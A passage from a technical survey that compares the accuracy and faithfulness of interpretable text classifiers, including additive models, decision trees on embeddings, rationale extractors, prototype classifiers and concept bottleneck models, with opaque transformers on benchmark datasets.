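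Zhang and Mo did not test a transformer. On the same split of the posts, *PEACH* (Cao, Han and Chung, 2024) reports 85.5% for BERT, the Google model from which RoBERTa was developed, and 80.2% for RoBERTa. LinguaSynth is therefore competitive on this dataset, but topic classification is also the task where plain word counts do best.

Word counts are less suited to textual entailment, because the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A person is walking" follows from "A blonde woman is walking". In *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026) used logistic regression on 17 features, such as how many concepts in the second sentence match or contradict those in the first. The model was 96% accurate on pairs where the second sentence either follows from or contradicts the first, two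 points below RoBERTa. With neutral pairs included, its accuracy was 83%. Cao and colleagues measured 88.1% for RoBERTa on this three-way task, so the gap there is probably closer to five points.

### Too many weights, and words with too little meaning

With 20,000 words and 20 topics, LinguaSynth needs 400,000 weights for its word features alone. A person can't read them all, but can still follow a single prediction for a short post by checking the few weights that apply to it. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, consider a linear model with 303 non-zero weights practically a black box.

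A single word is also often a poor unit of explanation. "Cold" can be negative or positive depending on whether it describes soup or beer, and Cao and colleagues note that "party" could indicate politics or entertainment. A word's weight also depends on the other words in the model. If "waiter" and "rude" often occur together, training may give both a negative weight. An explanation based on these weights would be faithful to the model but would wrongly suggest that mentioning a waiter is a complaint.

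Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, tried to put such differences in readability on a numerical scale. Twenty experts rated types of model from 1 (most interpretable) to 5 on simplicity, transparency and explainability. The score combines the average rating $R_c$ on each criterion with the number of parameters $P$, each divided by the highest value for any model:

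$$IS=0.2\sum_{c=1}^{3}\frac{R_c}{R_{c,\max}}+0.4\,\frac{P}{P_{\max}}$$

Atrey and colleagues score a model by adding up values for its parts, and a higher score means a less interpretable model. Logistic regression scores 0.22, a small neural network 0.57 and BERT 1.00. The input format adds 0.25 for word counts, 0.50 for TF-IDF or 0.75 for word embeddings. Logistic regression that takes TF-IDF counts and BERT's rating of the review as inputs therefore scores 0.22 + 0.50 + 1.00 = 1.72.

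They then predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews in four product categories. The five ratings were equally common, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Logistic regression on TF-IDF features was 48% to 54% accurate, and BERT was 54% to 56% accurate. Accuracy generally rose as interpretability fell, but logistic regression beat the neural network on car products (49.9% against 48.1%). On office products, logistic regression with BERT's rating as an extra input was also more accurate than BERT alone (59.0% against 55.8%).

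The accuracies are more informative than the interpretability scale. BERT has 183.7 million parameters, so dividing by that number makes the parameter term almost zero for every other model. The smaller counts also look wrong, because Atrey and colleagues list three parameters for logistic regression and 67,845 for the neural network, which are exactly the counts for models with two inputs rather than one per word. Adding the scale's terms together also makes a small neural network on TF-IDF counts (1.07) score as less interpretable than BERT (1.00).

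### Additive models on clinical notes

An additive model computes its score from curves $g_i$ and, in some versions, pair terms $g_{ij}$:

$$s=\alpha+\sum_i g_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}g_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) notes that the pair terms make the model much more expressive while keeping it fairly interpretable. One occurrence of "cold" might contribute −1.5 and two occurrences −1.9, while a pair term could add 1.6 when "cold" and "beer" occur together. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that the curves are harder to read with more than two labels.

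*Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (Naylor, French and colleagues, 2021) was an early comparison that included such a model. The models predicted from hospital admission notes whether a patient would die during the stay. The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor.

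They also scored the explanations, each of which is a list $\phi(x)$ of contributions from the parts of the input. Infidelity measures how badly an explanation predicts the change in the output $f$ when random noise $I$ alters the input:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

If the explanation implies that a change will raise the score by 1.5 and the score rises by 1.2, the squared error is 0.09. Sensitivity, which Naylor and colleagues call local Lipschitz, is the largest change in the explanation relative to a small change in the text:

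$$\text{sensitivity}=\max_{x'\text{ near }x}\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

The small changes replaced about a tenth of the words with others of similar meaning. Lower scores are better on both measures. In the results below, BigBird is a transformer for long texts, the boosting machine is an additive model, and integrated gradients is a post-hoc method for neural networks.

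| Model and explanation | AUC | Infidelity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird, integrated gradients | 0.836 | 0.0344 | 21.5 |
| Logistic regression, true contributions | 0.811 | 0.0019 | 1.84 |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 0.811 | 0.0018 | 0.41 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.793 | 0.0006 | 0.11 |
| Explainable boosting machine, true contributions | 0.765 | 0.0036 | 2.10 |

Naylor and colleagues propose using such figures to draw a Pareto frontier. BigBird, which predicts best, would be at one end. The random forest would be at the other, although it is an opaque average of many trees and is explained post hoc. Logistic regression's true contributions also score worse on infidelity than SHAP's approximation of them. Naylor and colleagues call this result counterintuitive, and a measure that ranks an approximation above the truth can't be a reliable test of faithfulness.

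The study also shows how hard it can be to find a good simple model for text. After an hour, an algorithm that searches for the best possible decision tree had produced one with an AUC of 0.51, barely better than chance. Three other methods for finding optimal trees or rule lists could not finish in a reasonable time.

Later work on the same task used much stronger models. Karthikeyan K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, split each note into eight sections, such as medical history and physical exam. In their design, called CALM, a language model reads each section separately and a small output layer turns the result into a contribution $\ell_i$. The prediction comes from the average over all $M$ sections:

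$$z=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell_i+b$$

CALM, an additive model from 2025, had an AUC of 0.862 using the language model Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.874 for Qwen3-8B given the whole note. The comparison is fair because only the additive constraint differs. CALM also beat BigBird, an opaque model from 2021.

The gap looks larger on a measure based on precision and recall, which is stricter here because only about a tenth of the patients died. On that measure, Qwen3-8B fell from 0.532 to 0.496. Adding terms for pairs of sections gave 0.482 to 0.504, depending on the settings. Training CALM to imitate the opaque model raised its score more, to as much as 0.517.

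CALM's explanation is exact but coarse. It can show that the section on the present illness raised the predicted risk, but not which words did so. In a version that uses 50 short question-and-answer pairs instead of sections, Karthikeyan K and colleagues found that "Room air" and "Room air (RA)" received different risk scores, although they mean the same thing.

### Decision trees on pretrained embeddings

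To train a decision tree, an algorithm typically chooses at each step the question that most reduces uncertainty about the label. If half of 100 reviews are negative, the uncertainty about a review's label is one bit. A question that splits them into two groups of 50, one with 45 negative reviews and the other with five, reduces the average uncertainty to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53.

Because single words make ambiguous questions, Cao and colleagues built their trees on the output of a transformer. Their method, PEACH, has four steps:

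1. Train a transformer further on the labelled texts and take the 768 numbers with which it represents each text.
2. Reduce them to between 31 and 220 features, for example by averaging numbers that rise and fall together.
3. Train a decision tree, or a random forest of several trees, on these features.
4. Label each branching point with a cloud of the most characteristic words in the texts that reach it.

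Cao and colleagues report that PEACH matches or beats the transformers, but on several datasets this holds only for forests:

| Dataset | Transformer | Best forest | Best single tree | Rules in that tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC News, 5 topics | 96.9% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 7 |
| SST2, 2 sentiments | 93.2% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 38 |
| IMDB, 2 sentiments | 89.2% | 89.3% | 88.4% | 702 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 20 topics | 85.5% | 84.9% | 81.5% | 119 |
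| Ohsumed, 23 diseases | 65.5% | 65.1% | 56.6% | 616 |

Seven rules are enough to classify articles in the BBC News dataset, but on Ohsumed, a dataset of medical abstracts, a single tree has 616 rules and is nine percentage points less accurate than the transformer. Cao and colleagues consider the forests too crowded to display.

Even a small PEACH tree explains less than it seems to, because the transformer has already learned to separate the labels before the tree is applied, and that part of the computation stays opaque. Each split in the tree tests an average of embedding dimensions that have no named meaning. The word cloud at each node only describes the texts that reach it, so editing the cloud would not change any prediction. The clouds are post-hoc explanations attached to an interpretable structure, although the judges in Cao and colleagues' study preferred them to LIME's explanations.

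Rules about the words themselves avoid this problem. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (2026) describes a classifier that learns such rules using training examples from a language model. The classifier approaches the performance of transformers and makes predictions without the language model.

### Passing hard cases to an opaque model

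Wang and Lin combine an interpretable model with an opaque one, so the interpretable model doesn't have to handle every text. In their linear version, the interpretable model labels a text positive if its score is above an upper threshold and negative if its score is below a lower one. The opaque model labels everything in between. With thresholds of −1 and +1, the running example's score of −0.4 would send it to the opaque model, while the linear model, whose weights are visible, would label a review with a score of −3 negative.

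Wang and Lin define transparency as the share of texts that the interpretable model handles. Training balances accuracy, transparency and the size of the interpretable model, and changing the balance produces a frontier from fully opaque (0%) to fully interpretable (100%). On census data, raising transparency from 0% to 50% barely reduced accuracy.

One text task was to predict whether Yelp users would vote a review of a doctor useful. As transparency rose, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster. The linear part of one hybrid classified 51.7% of the reviews, and the hybrid's overall accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. A second task was to predict the financial success of films from reviews. Hybrids with a little transparency slightly outperformed the opaque model, but the test set had only 124 films, so one film changes accuracy by 0.8 points. The opaque models were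 boosted trees and small neural networks on word counts, so the trade-off may look different with a transformer.

The interpretable part can be simple to follow and still not make sense. For example, one of the Yelp rules classifies a review as useful if it contains "age" and does not contain "worth", and it is hard to see why this should work.

*Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a newer combination, in which logistic regression on TF-IDF counts narrows down the possible labels, and the resulting set shapes the prompt for a language model. This can make the language model more efficient to use, but it doesn't explain the model's final choice. Wang and Lin's design does give complete explanations for the texts that its interpretable part handles, but these tend to be the clear-cut ones, and a mixed review would still get its label from the opaque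 model.

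## Benchmark comparisons with classifiers that quote the text or cite examples

Linear models on words are easy to follow but largely ignore context. Other designs use a neural network, which takes context into account, but restrict the information it can use. A select-then-predict model classifies a review from a short quotation, and a prototype classifier uses the review's similarity to stored examples. The user can see the quotation or examples behind the label, although the network that processes the words remains opaque.

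### How a select-then-predict model works

The basic design, from Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, has four steps:

1. A selector network reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of selection.
2. It draws a rationale from these probabilities, for example "food was cold".
3. A predictor network receives only those words and computes the label or rating.
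4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce a single loss.

Nobody marks the right words in the training data, so the loss has to guide the selector towards them. For a correct rating $y$ and a selection $z$, in which $z_t$ is 1 if the model keeps word $t$ and 0 if it drops it, the loss is

$$\big(\hat y(z)-y\big)^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the squared error of the rating $\hat y(z)$ that the predictor computes from the selected words. The second is a penalty for every word kept, and the third is a penalty for every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours whole phrases. In the running example, "The food was cold but the staff were kind", the phrase "food was cold" has three words and two switches. Keeping only "cold" and "kind" takes two words but three switches. For one of their tasks, Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$.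 The longer rationale then has the smaller penalty, $7\lambda_1$ compared with $8\lambda_1$.

That task was to predict separate ratings for the appearance, smell and feel of beers from reviews of about 145 words. The selector for appearance kept 14% of the words, and 96% of those came from sentences that annotators had marked as describing appearance, compared with 38% for a linear model on words and word pairs. Even when the rationales were short, the error in the predicted ratings was close to that of a network given the full text.

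On a second task, finding similar questions in a forum about the Ubuntu operating system, rationales did slightly better than the full body of the question. Mean average precision, which is higher when matching questions rank nearer the top of the list, was 54.6 with rationales containing 12% of the words and 53.0 with the full body. The questions contained many irrelevant details, and their titles alone scored 60.0.

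### Why the selector is hard to train

A neural network learns from gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. But each word is either in the rationale or out of it, so a small change in the selector usually leaves the selection the same and occasionally removes a whole word. Averaging the loss over all possible selections would solve this, but a nine-word review has 512 of them and a 145-word review has about $4\times10^{43}$.

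Lei and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient from a few random selections, using the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_z[\text{loss}(z)]=\mathbb E_z\big[\text{loss}(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z\mid x)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the selector's parameters and $p_\theta(z\mid x)$ is the probability of selection $z$ for text $x$. In effect, training makes selections with a low loss more likely. The estimate is noisy because it uses so few of the possible selections. The two networks also depend on each other: a predictor that has only received poor rationales gives the selector little information about which words would be better.

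In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained a BERT version of Lei and colleagues' model on SST, a dataset of film-review sentences, from five random starting points. The results were unstable, with macro-F1 ranging from 47 to 84. The model also tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so they fixed the length of the rationale for the test.

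Their alternative, FRESH, avoids joint training. It first trains an ordinary BERT classifier on full texts and uses that classifier's attention weights or gradients to score the words. It then trains a second classifier on only the highest-scoring words, for example the top 20%. The second classifier makes the prediction and receives only those words, so the scores do not need to explain the first classifier faithfully. With attention scores, FRESH's results on SST stayed between 80 and 82 across the random starts.

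Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, keep the joint training but replace the random draw with an optimization problem that has a usable gradient. The selector gives each word a score $s_t$, and the model finds

$$\hat z=\arg\max_{z\in[0,1]^L}\Big(\sum_t s_tz_t+\sum_t r_t z_tz_{t+1}-\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2\Big)\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_t z_t\le B$$

Here $L$ is the length of the text, $B$ is the budget of words and $r_t$ is a small reward for keeping neighbouring words. A word can be partly selected during training, and the squared term makes its share change gradually with the scores. Suppose "cold" scores 2.0, "kind" 1.6 and every other word at most 0.4. With a budget of one word and no reward for neighbours, "cold" gets a share of 0.7 and "kind" gets 0.3. If the score of "kind" rises to 1.7, the shares move to 0.65 and 0.35, so even a small change in score provides a training signal.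 For testing, Guerreiro and Martins scale the scores up, which pushes the shares close to 0 or 1.

Results for rationale models also depend heavily on tuning. Both teams tested a 2019 method by Bastings, Aziz and Titov on SST. It scored about 60 for Jain and colleagues, who did not search for good settings, and 80 for Guerreiro and Martins, who did search but used a weaker type of network.

### How much accuracy the quotation costs

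The figures below are macro-F1 scores. For FRESH, each score is the best of four variants on that dataset, so its gaps look slightly smaller than they would for a variant chosen in advance.

| Dataset and task | Model | Words kept | Full text | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, sentiment of sentences | FRESH | 20% | 90 | 81 |
| SST, sentiment of sentences | SPECTRA | 20% | 83 | 80 |
| AG News, news topics | FRESH | 20% | 94 | 91 |
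| AG News, news topics | SPECTRA | 20% | 93 | 92 |
| Movies, sentiment of long reviews | FRESH | 30% | 95 | 94 |
| IMDB, sentiment of film reviews | SPECTRA | 20% | 90 | 90 |
| Hotels, opinion of the location | SPECTRA | 15% | 87 | 91 |
| Evidence Inference, results of medical trials | FRESH | 10% | 73 | 68 |
| MultiRC, whether an answer fits a passage | FRESH | 20% | 68 | 67 |

On SST, the gap is nine points for FRESH and three for SPECTRA. Their rationale models are about equally accurate, so the difference comes from the full-sentence models they are compared with. FRESH uses BERT, while SPECTRA uses recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text word by word. With BERT, accuracy is seven points higher on full sentences but only one point higher on rationales. The two methods also select words differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the network. It does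 suggest that a stronger model can use information in the rest of the sentence that a weaker one can't, and that a short quotation leaves this information out.

The smallest gaps also need careful interpretation. The full-text model did poorly on MultiRC, so coming within a point of it is a modest result. On Hotels, the rationale model beat the full-text model by four points, perhaps because most of a hotel review has nothing to do with the location. But the test set has only 200 reviews, so that lead amounts to about eight reviews.

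### Rationales from predictors that read everything

Another way to avoid the loss in performance is to let the predictor read the full text. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) trains a classifier together with a model that scores its input words. The training objective rewards the classifier for relying on the highest-scoring words and the scoring model for agreeing with words that people marked. Choosing the top words still has no gradient, so the first reward can train the scoring model only if the two models share an encoder, the part that turns text into numbers.

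On SST, three versions of UNIREX were 93.0% to 93.8% accurate, compared with 93.8% for the same transformer without the extra training. However, UNIREX computes the label from the full text rather than from the quoted words alone, so the training encourages the classifier to depend on those words but does not guarantee that it does.

Two more recent methods also start from a classifier that uses the full text. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) takes a trained classifier and searches for a set of words that supports the label while the remaining words do not. Other terms in the optimization objective keep the set small and favour connected passages. Because the explanation is post hoc, the classifier's accuracy is unaffected.

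Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-of-Evidence*, use hourly measurements, such as vital signs, and short passages of radiology reports to predict whether hospital patients will die. They first train the predictor on all the evidence, then freeze it and train a small selector to rank the hours and passages. For each prediction, a search adds one piece of evidence at a time until a small set reproduces the prediction from the full data. With five pieces, the AUC was 0.800, compared with 0.806 for the full data. Across six tasks, including fault detection in computer systems, five pieces preserved at least 98% of the full model's AUC.

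This is weaker evidence for select-then-predict models than it seems. The search tries to match the full model's probability, so the full model has to make its prediction before the search can choose the evidence. When Nnamdi and colleagues removed that part of the search, the AUC fell to 0.774. The predictor always had access to the results of chest X-rays and heart recordings. Text contributed little. The radiology reports without the hourly measurements gave an AUC of 0.56, little better than chance. Neither this study nor Brinner and Zarrieß's measures how much accuracy a text classifier loses when it never sees the words outside the rationale.

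### How a prototype classifier works

A prototype classifier explains a label by pointing to similar examples. In the design of Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023), in *This Reads Like That*, a pretrained transformer first turns the review into an embedding $e(x)$. The model measures the similarity between this embedding and each prototype $p_k$, multiplies each similarity by a learned weight $a_{ck}$, and adds the results to get a score for each label $c$:

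$$\text{score}_c(x)=\sum_k a_{ck}\,\text{sim}\big(e(x),p_k\big)$$

Suppose the running example has a similarity of 0.8 to "The soup arrived lukewarm", a negative prototype with a weight of 1.5, and 0.6 to "Our waiter was lovely", a positive prototype with a weight of 1.4. With no other prototypes, the negative score is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and the positive score is 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84, so the label is negative. During training, a prototype can be any point in the embedding space, which people can't read. The training procedure therefore regularly moves each prototype to the nearest training example with the same label, so that every final prototype corresponds to a real text the user can look up.

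An earlier model, Friedrich and colleagues' Proto-Trex of 2022, also combined prototypes with a pretrained language model. Fanconi and colleagues changed the measure of similarity. A pretrained embedding contains information about many things besides sentiment, so two reviews may be close for an irrelevant reason. They give each dimension $i$ of the embeddings $u$ and $v$ a learned weight $w_i$:

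$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i w_iu_iv_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_iu_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_iv_i^2}}$$

With BERT on AG News, these weights raised accuracy by more than seven points.

To measure the performance gap, Fanconi and colleagues replaced the prototypes with a dense output layer, which computes the label directly from the embedding. They kept the encoder and the rest of the set-up the same.

| Encoder | Movie reviews, dense | Movie reviews, prototypes | AG News, dense | AG News, prototypes |
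|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.12% | 82.14% | 90.29% | 86.38% |
| GPT-2 | 77.87% | 75.44% | 89.47% | 87.25% |
| MPNet | 85.12% | 79.55% | 89.35% | 88.09% |
| RoBERTa | 84.37% | 77.51% | 89.14% | 87.45% |

The gap is three to four points for BERT, a little over two for GPT-2, and almost seven for RoBERTa on movie reviews. MPNet, another transformer, has a gap of 5.6 points on movie reviews, but this figure is uncertain because its dense score is identical to BERT's, which may be a copying error.

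The comparison isolates the effect of the output layer well, but it understates how much performance a user gives up, because Fanconi and colleagues kept the encoders frozen, whereas developers usually train the whole transformer on the task. On AG News, both the fully trained RoBERTa and the logistic regression in Cunha and colleagues' benchmark scored more than three points higher than the best prototype model, although the two studies used different set-ups and measures. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that their models can't compete with the best opaque classifiers.

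### Why more prototypes help accuracy but not the reader

Fanconi and colleagues used ten prototypes per label and suggest that using more would raise accuracy. The ten negative prototypes have to cover every kind of complaint, so different complaints can match the same one. In their examples, a review that calls a film boring and another that objects to a clumsy last scene both match the prototype that begins "Plodding, poorly written, murky and weakly acted". More prototypes could give each review a closer match and let the model draw a finer boundary between the labels. But each prototype adds a term to the score, so a person who wants to check or predict the label has more examples to read and more similarities to add up.

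A user can see most of what determined a typical prediction by reading the three most influential prototypes. In one set of tests on movie reviews, removing the most influential prototype for each review lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 80.2%. Removing the top two lowered it to 62.2%, and removing the top three lowered it to 27.9%. The last figure is below chance because the remaining prototypes tend to favour the opposite label.

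The prototypes still don't show why two texts are similar. A similarity of 0.8 might reflect the complaint about food, the tone or the sentence structure, and the frozen encoder that produces it is opaque. Fanconi and colleagues highlight the words that matter most for each match, but this part of the explanation is post hoc because they find the words by removing them one at a time and measuring how far the similarity falls.

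### Scoring phrases and retrieving similar ones

Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021), in *SELFEXPLAIN*, combine quotations with examples by adding two layers to a transformer classifier. The local layer scores phrases of the input, such as "was cold", which a grammatical parser identifies. It estimates the probability of the predicted label $\hat y$ without phrase $j$ and subtracts this from the probability for the whole text:

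$$r_j=p(\hat y\mid\text{text})-p(\hat y\mid\text{text without phrase }j)$$

If the probability of "negative" is 0.80 for the running example and 0.55 without "was cold", the phrase has a relevance of 0.25. The layer estimates the second probability from the network's internal representations rather than by deleting the phrase and rerunning the classifier.

The global layer compares the text with a store of all the phrases in the training data and retrieves the five or ten most similar. For the running example, it might return "lukewarm soup" and "stone-cold chips". During training, each layer also predicts the label from its own phrases, which steers it towards relevant ones.

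The extra layers caused almost no loss of accuracy. The five-phrase version with RoBERTa scored 95.1% on SST with two labels, against 94.8% for RoBERTa alone, and 54.3% against 53.5% with five labels. On the TREC questions, it scored 97.6% against 97.0%, a difference of three questions out of 500. The only drop was 0.2 points, on TREC with XLNet, another transformer.

The reason is that an ordinary output layer still computes the label from the full text. The phrase scores and retrieved phrases are side outputs, so editing them would not change the prediction, even though people in the study rated the explanations well. Following the FRESH method, Rajagopal and colleagues also trained a separate BERT classifier on only the local layer's top phrases. It was 84% accurate on sentiment, compared with 90% for the full text. A classifier trained on only the retrieved phrases scored higher than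 the full text did. They suggest that these phrases help clarify the input, but the global layer has already processed the whole review, so its choice of phrases may encode the label.

### When the gap is small and when it grows

For classifiers that quote the text, the gap depends on how much of the text a reader needs. Guerreiro and Martins varied the share of words the model could quote. On IMDB reviews, quoting 2% of the words gave the same F1 score as quoting 20%, about 0.89, probably because long reviews repeat their verdict. On SST, reducing the share from 20% to 10% made almost no difference, but at 5%, or roughly one word per sentence, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.73. The drop on AG News was in between, from 0.92 at 20% to 0.87 at 2%, since a single name or term often identifies a news topic.

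Fixed percentage limits are particularly restrictive for short texts. Jain and colleagues' 30% limit allows more than 200 words of a typical film review, while a 20% limit allows about three words of an SST sentence. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) report in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* that human rationales cover 46% of the words in SST on average. A 20% limit therefore excludes more than half of what people considered relevant.

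The gap also grows when the label depends on a relation between parts of the text. Guerreiro and Martins tested this on textual entailment, with a model that could use the first sentence only through words it matched to words in the second. Without a limit on the number of matches, it scored 0.85 on one dataset and 0.73 on a more varied one, each within about a point of the unrestricted model. With at most four matches on the first dataset and six on the second, the scores fell to 0.82 and 0.68, four and six points below the unrestricted model. Mixed reviews may pose a similar problem. "Food was cold" is a good quotation for a negative label, but a predictor given only that quotation can't weigh the complaint against the review's praise, and the penalty on length makes the selector less likely to quote both.

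The effect of the missing words also varies between models. Kamp and colleagues trained four small transformers on six datasets and compared their confidence on full texts with their confidence on the human rationales alone. BERT was generally less confident with only the rationale, while ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size, was generally more confident. A gap measured with BERT may therefore be larger or smaller with another model, even on the same task and quotations.

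Prototype models have a different weakness. They process the whole text but represent it only by its similarity to a few examples. This should work better for classifying topics than sentiment, since articles about football share much of their vocabulary, whereas two film reviews can share most of their words and reach opposite verdicts. Fanconi and colleagues' results partly fit this. RoBERTa lost 1.7 points on news topics and 6.9 on movie reviews, and the gap for GPT-2 was also slightly smaller on news. But BERT lost more on news (3.9 points) than on reviews (3.0).

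## Benchmark comparisons with classifiers that decide through named concepts

A prototype classifier shows which stored review a new one resembles, but not how the two are alike. A concept bottleneck model instead scores each text on a list of named properties, such as food quality, and computes the label from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for images in 2020, and other researchers have since adapted it to text.

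### How a concept bottleneck labels a review

Suppose a review classifier uses three concepts (food, service and price) and scores each from −1 (bad) to +1 (good), with 0 for any concept the review doesn't mention. A transformer turns the review into an embedding, and a small layer turns the embedding into the three scores. A linear layer then combines the scores into a probability of "positive", as logistic regression does with word counts.

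For the running example, "The food was cold but the staff were kind", suppose the network underrates the complaint, perhaps because "cold" often described drinks in the training data. With invented weights of 1.5 for food, 1.0 for service and 0.6 for price, the calculation is:

| | Constant | Food | Service | Price | Sum | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the network | – | −0.2 | +0.8 | 0 | – | – |
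| Contributions to the sum | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.8 | 0 | +0.7 | 67% |
| Contributions after a user sets food to −0.9 | +0.2 | −1.35 | +0.8 | 0 | −0.35 | 41% |

The customer gave two stars, so the first label, positive, is wrong. A user who reads the review can see that a value of −0.2 is too mild for cold food. Changing it to −0.9 flips the label to negative. The user can make this change and predict its effect from the weight without understanding the transformer.

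Only the three scores reach the output, so this is a hard bottleneck. In a version with a residual, the unnamed channel could outweigh the correction, as it did for the sarcastic review about cold soup.

### Independent and joint training

A concept bottleneck has two parts to train: the network $q$ that scores the concepts and the layer $g$ that computes the label from the scores. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, compared several ways to do it. In independent training, each part has its own loss. For a text $x$ with correct concept labels $c$ and correct label $y$, the two losses are

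$$\mathcal L\big(q(x),\,c\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathcal L\big(g(c),\,y\big)$$

The label layer learns from the correct concept labels and receives the network's own, imperfect scores only when the model is in use. Joint training combines both aims in one loss, in which $\gamma$ sets the importance of the concepts:

$$\mathcal L\big(g(q(x)),\,y\big)+\gamma\,\mathcal L\big(q(x),\,c\big)$$

Now a wrong prediction also changes the concept scores. If the model labels a sarcastic review "positive", training may lower its food score even though the review never mentions food. This can raise accuracy, but it is also a source of leakage.

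Tan and colleagues found that joint training gave the most accurate labels and concepts, whereas in earlier work on images the training methods had performed about equally well. The researchers suggest that a pretrained language model benefits more because joint training lets it adapt to both tasks at once. *Chat-CBM* (2025), a design for images, instead trains its parts independently to limit leakage and make users' corrections more effective. Concept accuracy can't show which choice is better, because scores of −0.2 and −0.9 both count as "negative", even though the difference between them can carry extra information.

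### Where the concepts come from

Tan and colleagues used restaurant reviews from the CEBaB dataset, which people had labelled for four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. They asked ChatGPT for further concepts, such as waiting time, and had it label the reviews for those too.

In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to propose concepts and to score texts on them. Their method starts with an empty list of concepts and runs for 30 rounds. In each round, the method looks for training texts that have similar concept scores but the model labels badly. For example, two reviews may both praise the food and the atmosphere, but one gives five stars and the other three because the menu was limited. GPT-4 proposes a concept that could separate them, such as "menu variety", and the method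 keeps it if predictions improve. To score a text, GPT-4 answers a question about each concept, and the method converts the answer to +1, −1 or 0.

Scoring concepts by querying a language model takes one query per concept for every text, so a dataset with 560,000 texts and 476 concepts would take about 267 million queries. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CB-LLM, which avoids these queries by using ChatGPT only to propose the concepts. A smaller model scores them by comparing the embedding of each concept's name with the embedding of the text. A concept layer on top of RoBERTa then learns to reproduce these scores.

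ECO-Concept, from *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), starts with unnamed concepts. The model divides its attention to each word among 20 concepts and scores each concept by its total share over the text. A language model later describes what each concept responds to.

*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) presents the last design, CT-CBM. It adds concepts from a large pool until a residual would contribute little more.

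### Results against opaque models

The table gives accuracy on selected tasks. The opaque model, fine-tuned on each task, is GPT-3.5 in the rows for Ludan and colleagues, BERT in the rows for CT-CBM, and RoBERTa in the rest.

| Design | Dataset and task | Concepts | Opaque model | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | CEBaB, stars for restaurants | 4 | 71.4% | 71.0% |
| ECO-Concept | CEBaB, stars for restaurants | 20 | 68.2% | 69.7% |
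| ECO-Concept | IMDB, sentiment of film reviews | 20 | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Ludan and colleagues | Amazon, sentiment of reviews | up to 30 | 96.4% | 97.2% |
| Ludan and colleagues | Patents, subject area | up to 30 | 60.4% | 46.4% |
| Ludan and colleagues | Fake news detection | up to 30 | 95.0% | 75.5% |
| CB-LLM, uncorrected scores | Yelp, sentiment of reviews | 248 | 97.8% | 93.1% |
| CB-LLM, corrected scores | Yelp, sentiment of reviews | 248 | 97.8% | 98.1% |
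| CT-CBM | AG News, news topics | 12 | 91.0% | 90.6% |
| CT-CBM | Medical Abstracts, conditions | 15 | 62.7% | 56.7% |

The bottleneck roughly matches the opaque model on sentiment and news topics, but does much worse on patents and fake news. Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment splits easily into independent parts, since a reader can judge the food without knowing about the service. In fake news, whether a claim is accurate may depend on when someone made it, and a linear layer that adds up separate scores can't represent that dependence.

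GPT-4 also does the reading in Ludan and colleagues' design, so it is a better baseline for measuring the loss in accuracy. With at most ten examples in its prompt, GPT-4 was 84.2% accurate on fake news and 90.8% on AG News, compared with 75.5% and 86.0% for the bottleneck, which had about 250 training texts. On three sentiment tasks, the bottleneck averaged 89.6% and GPT-4 averaged 84.0%, but almost all of that lead came from one dataset of poems. Three members of the team checked the concepts for six datasets for faults such as duplicates, subjective questions and concepts that restated the task. The poem concepts were the worst, with high rates of nearly every fault.

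### Why a bottleneck can match or beat its baseline

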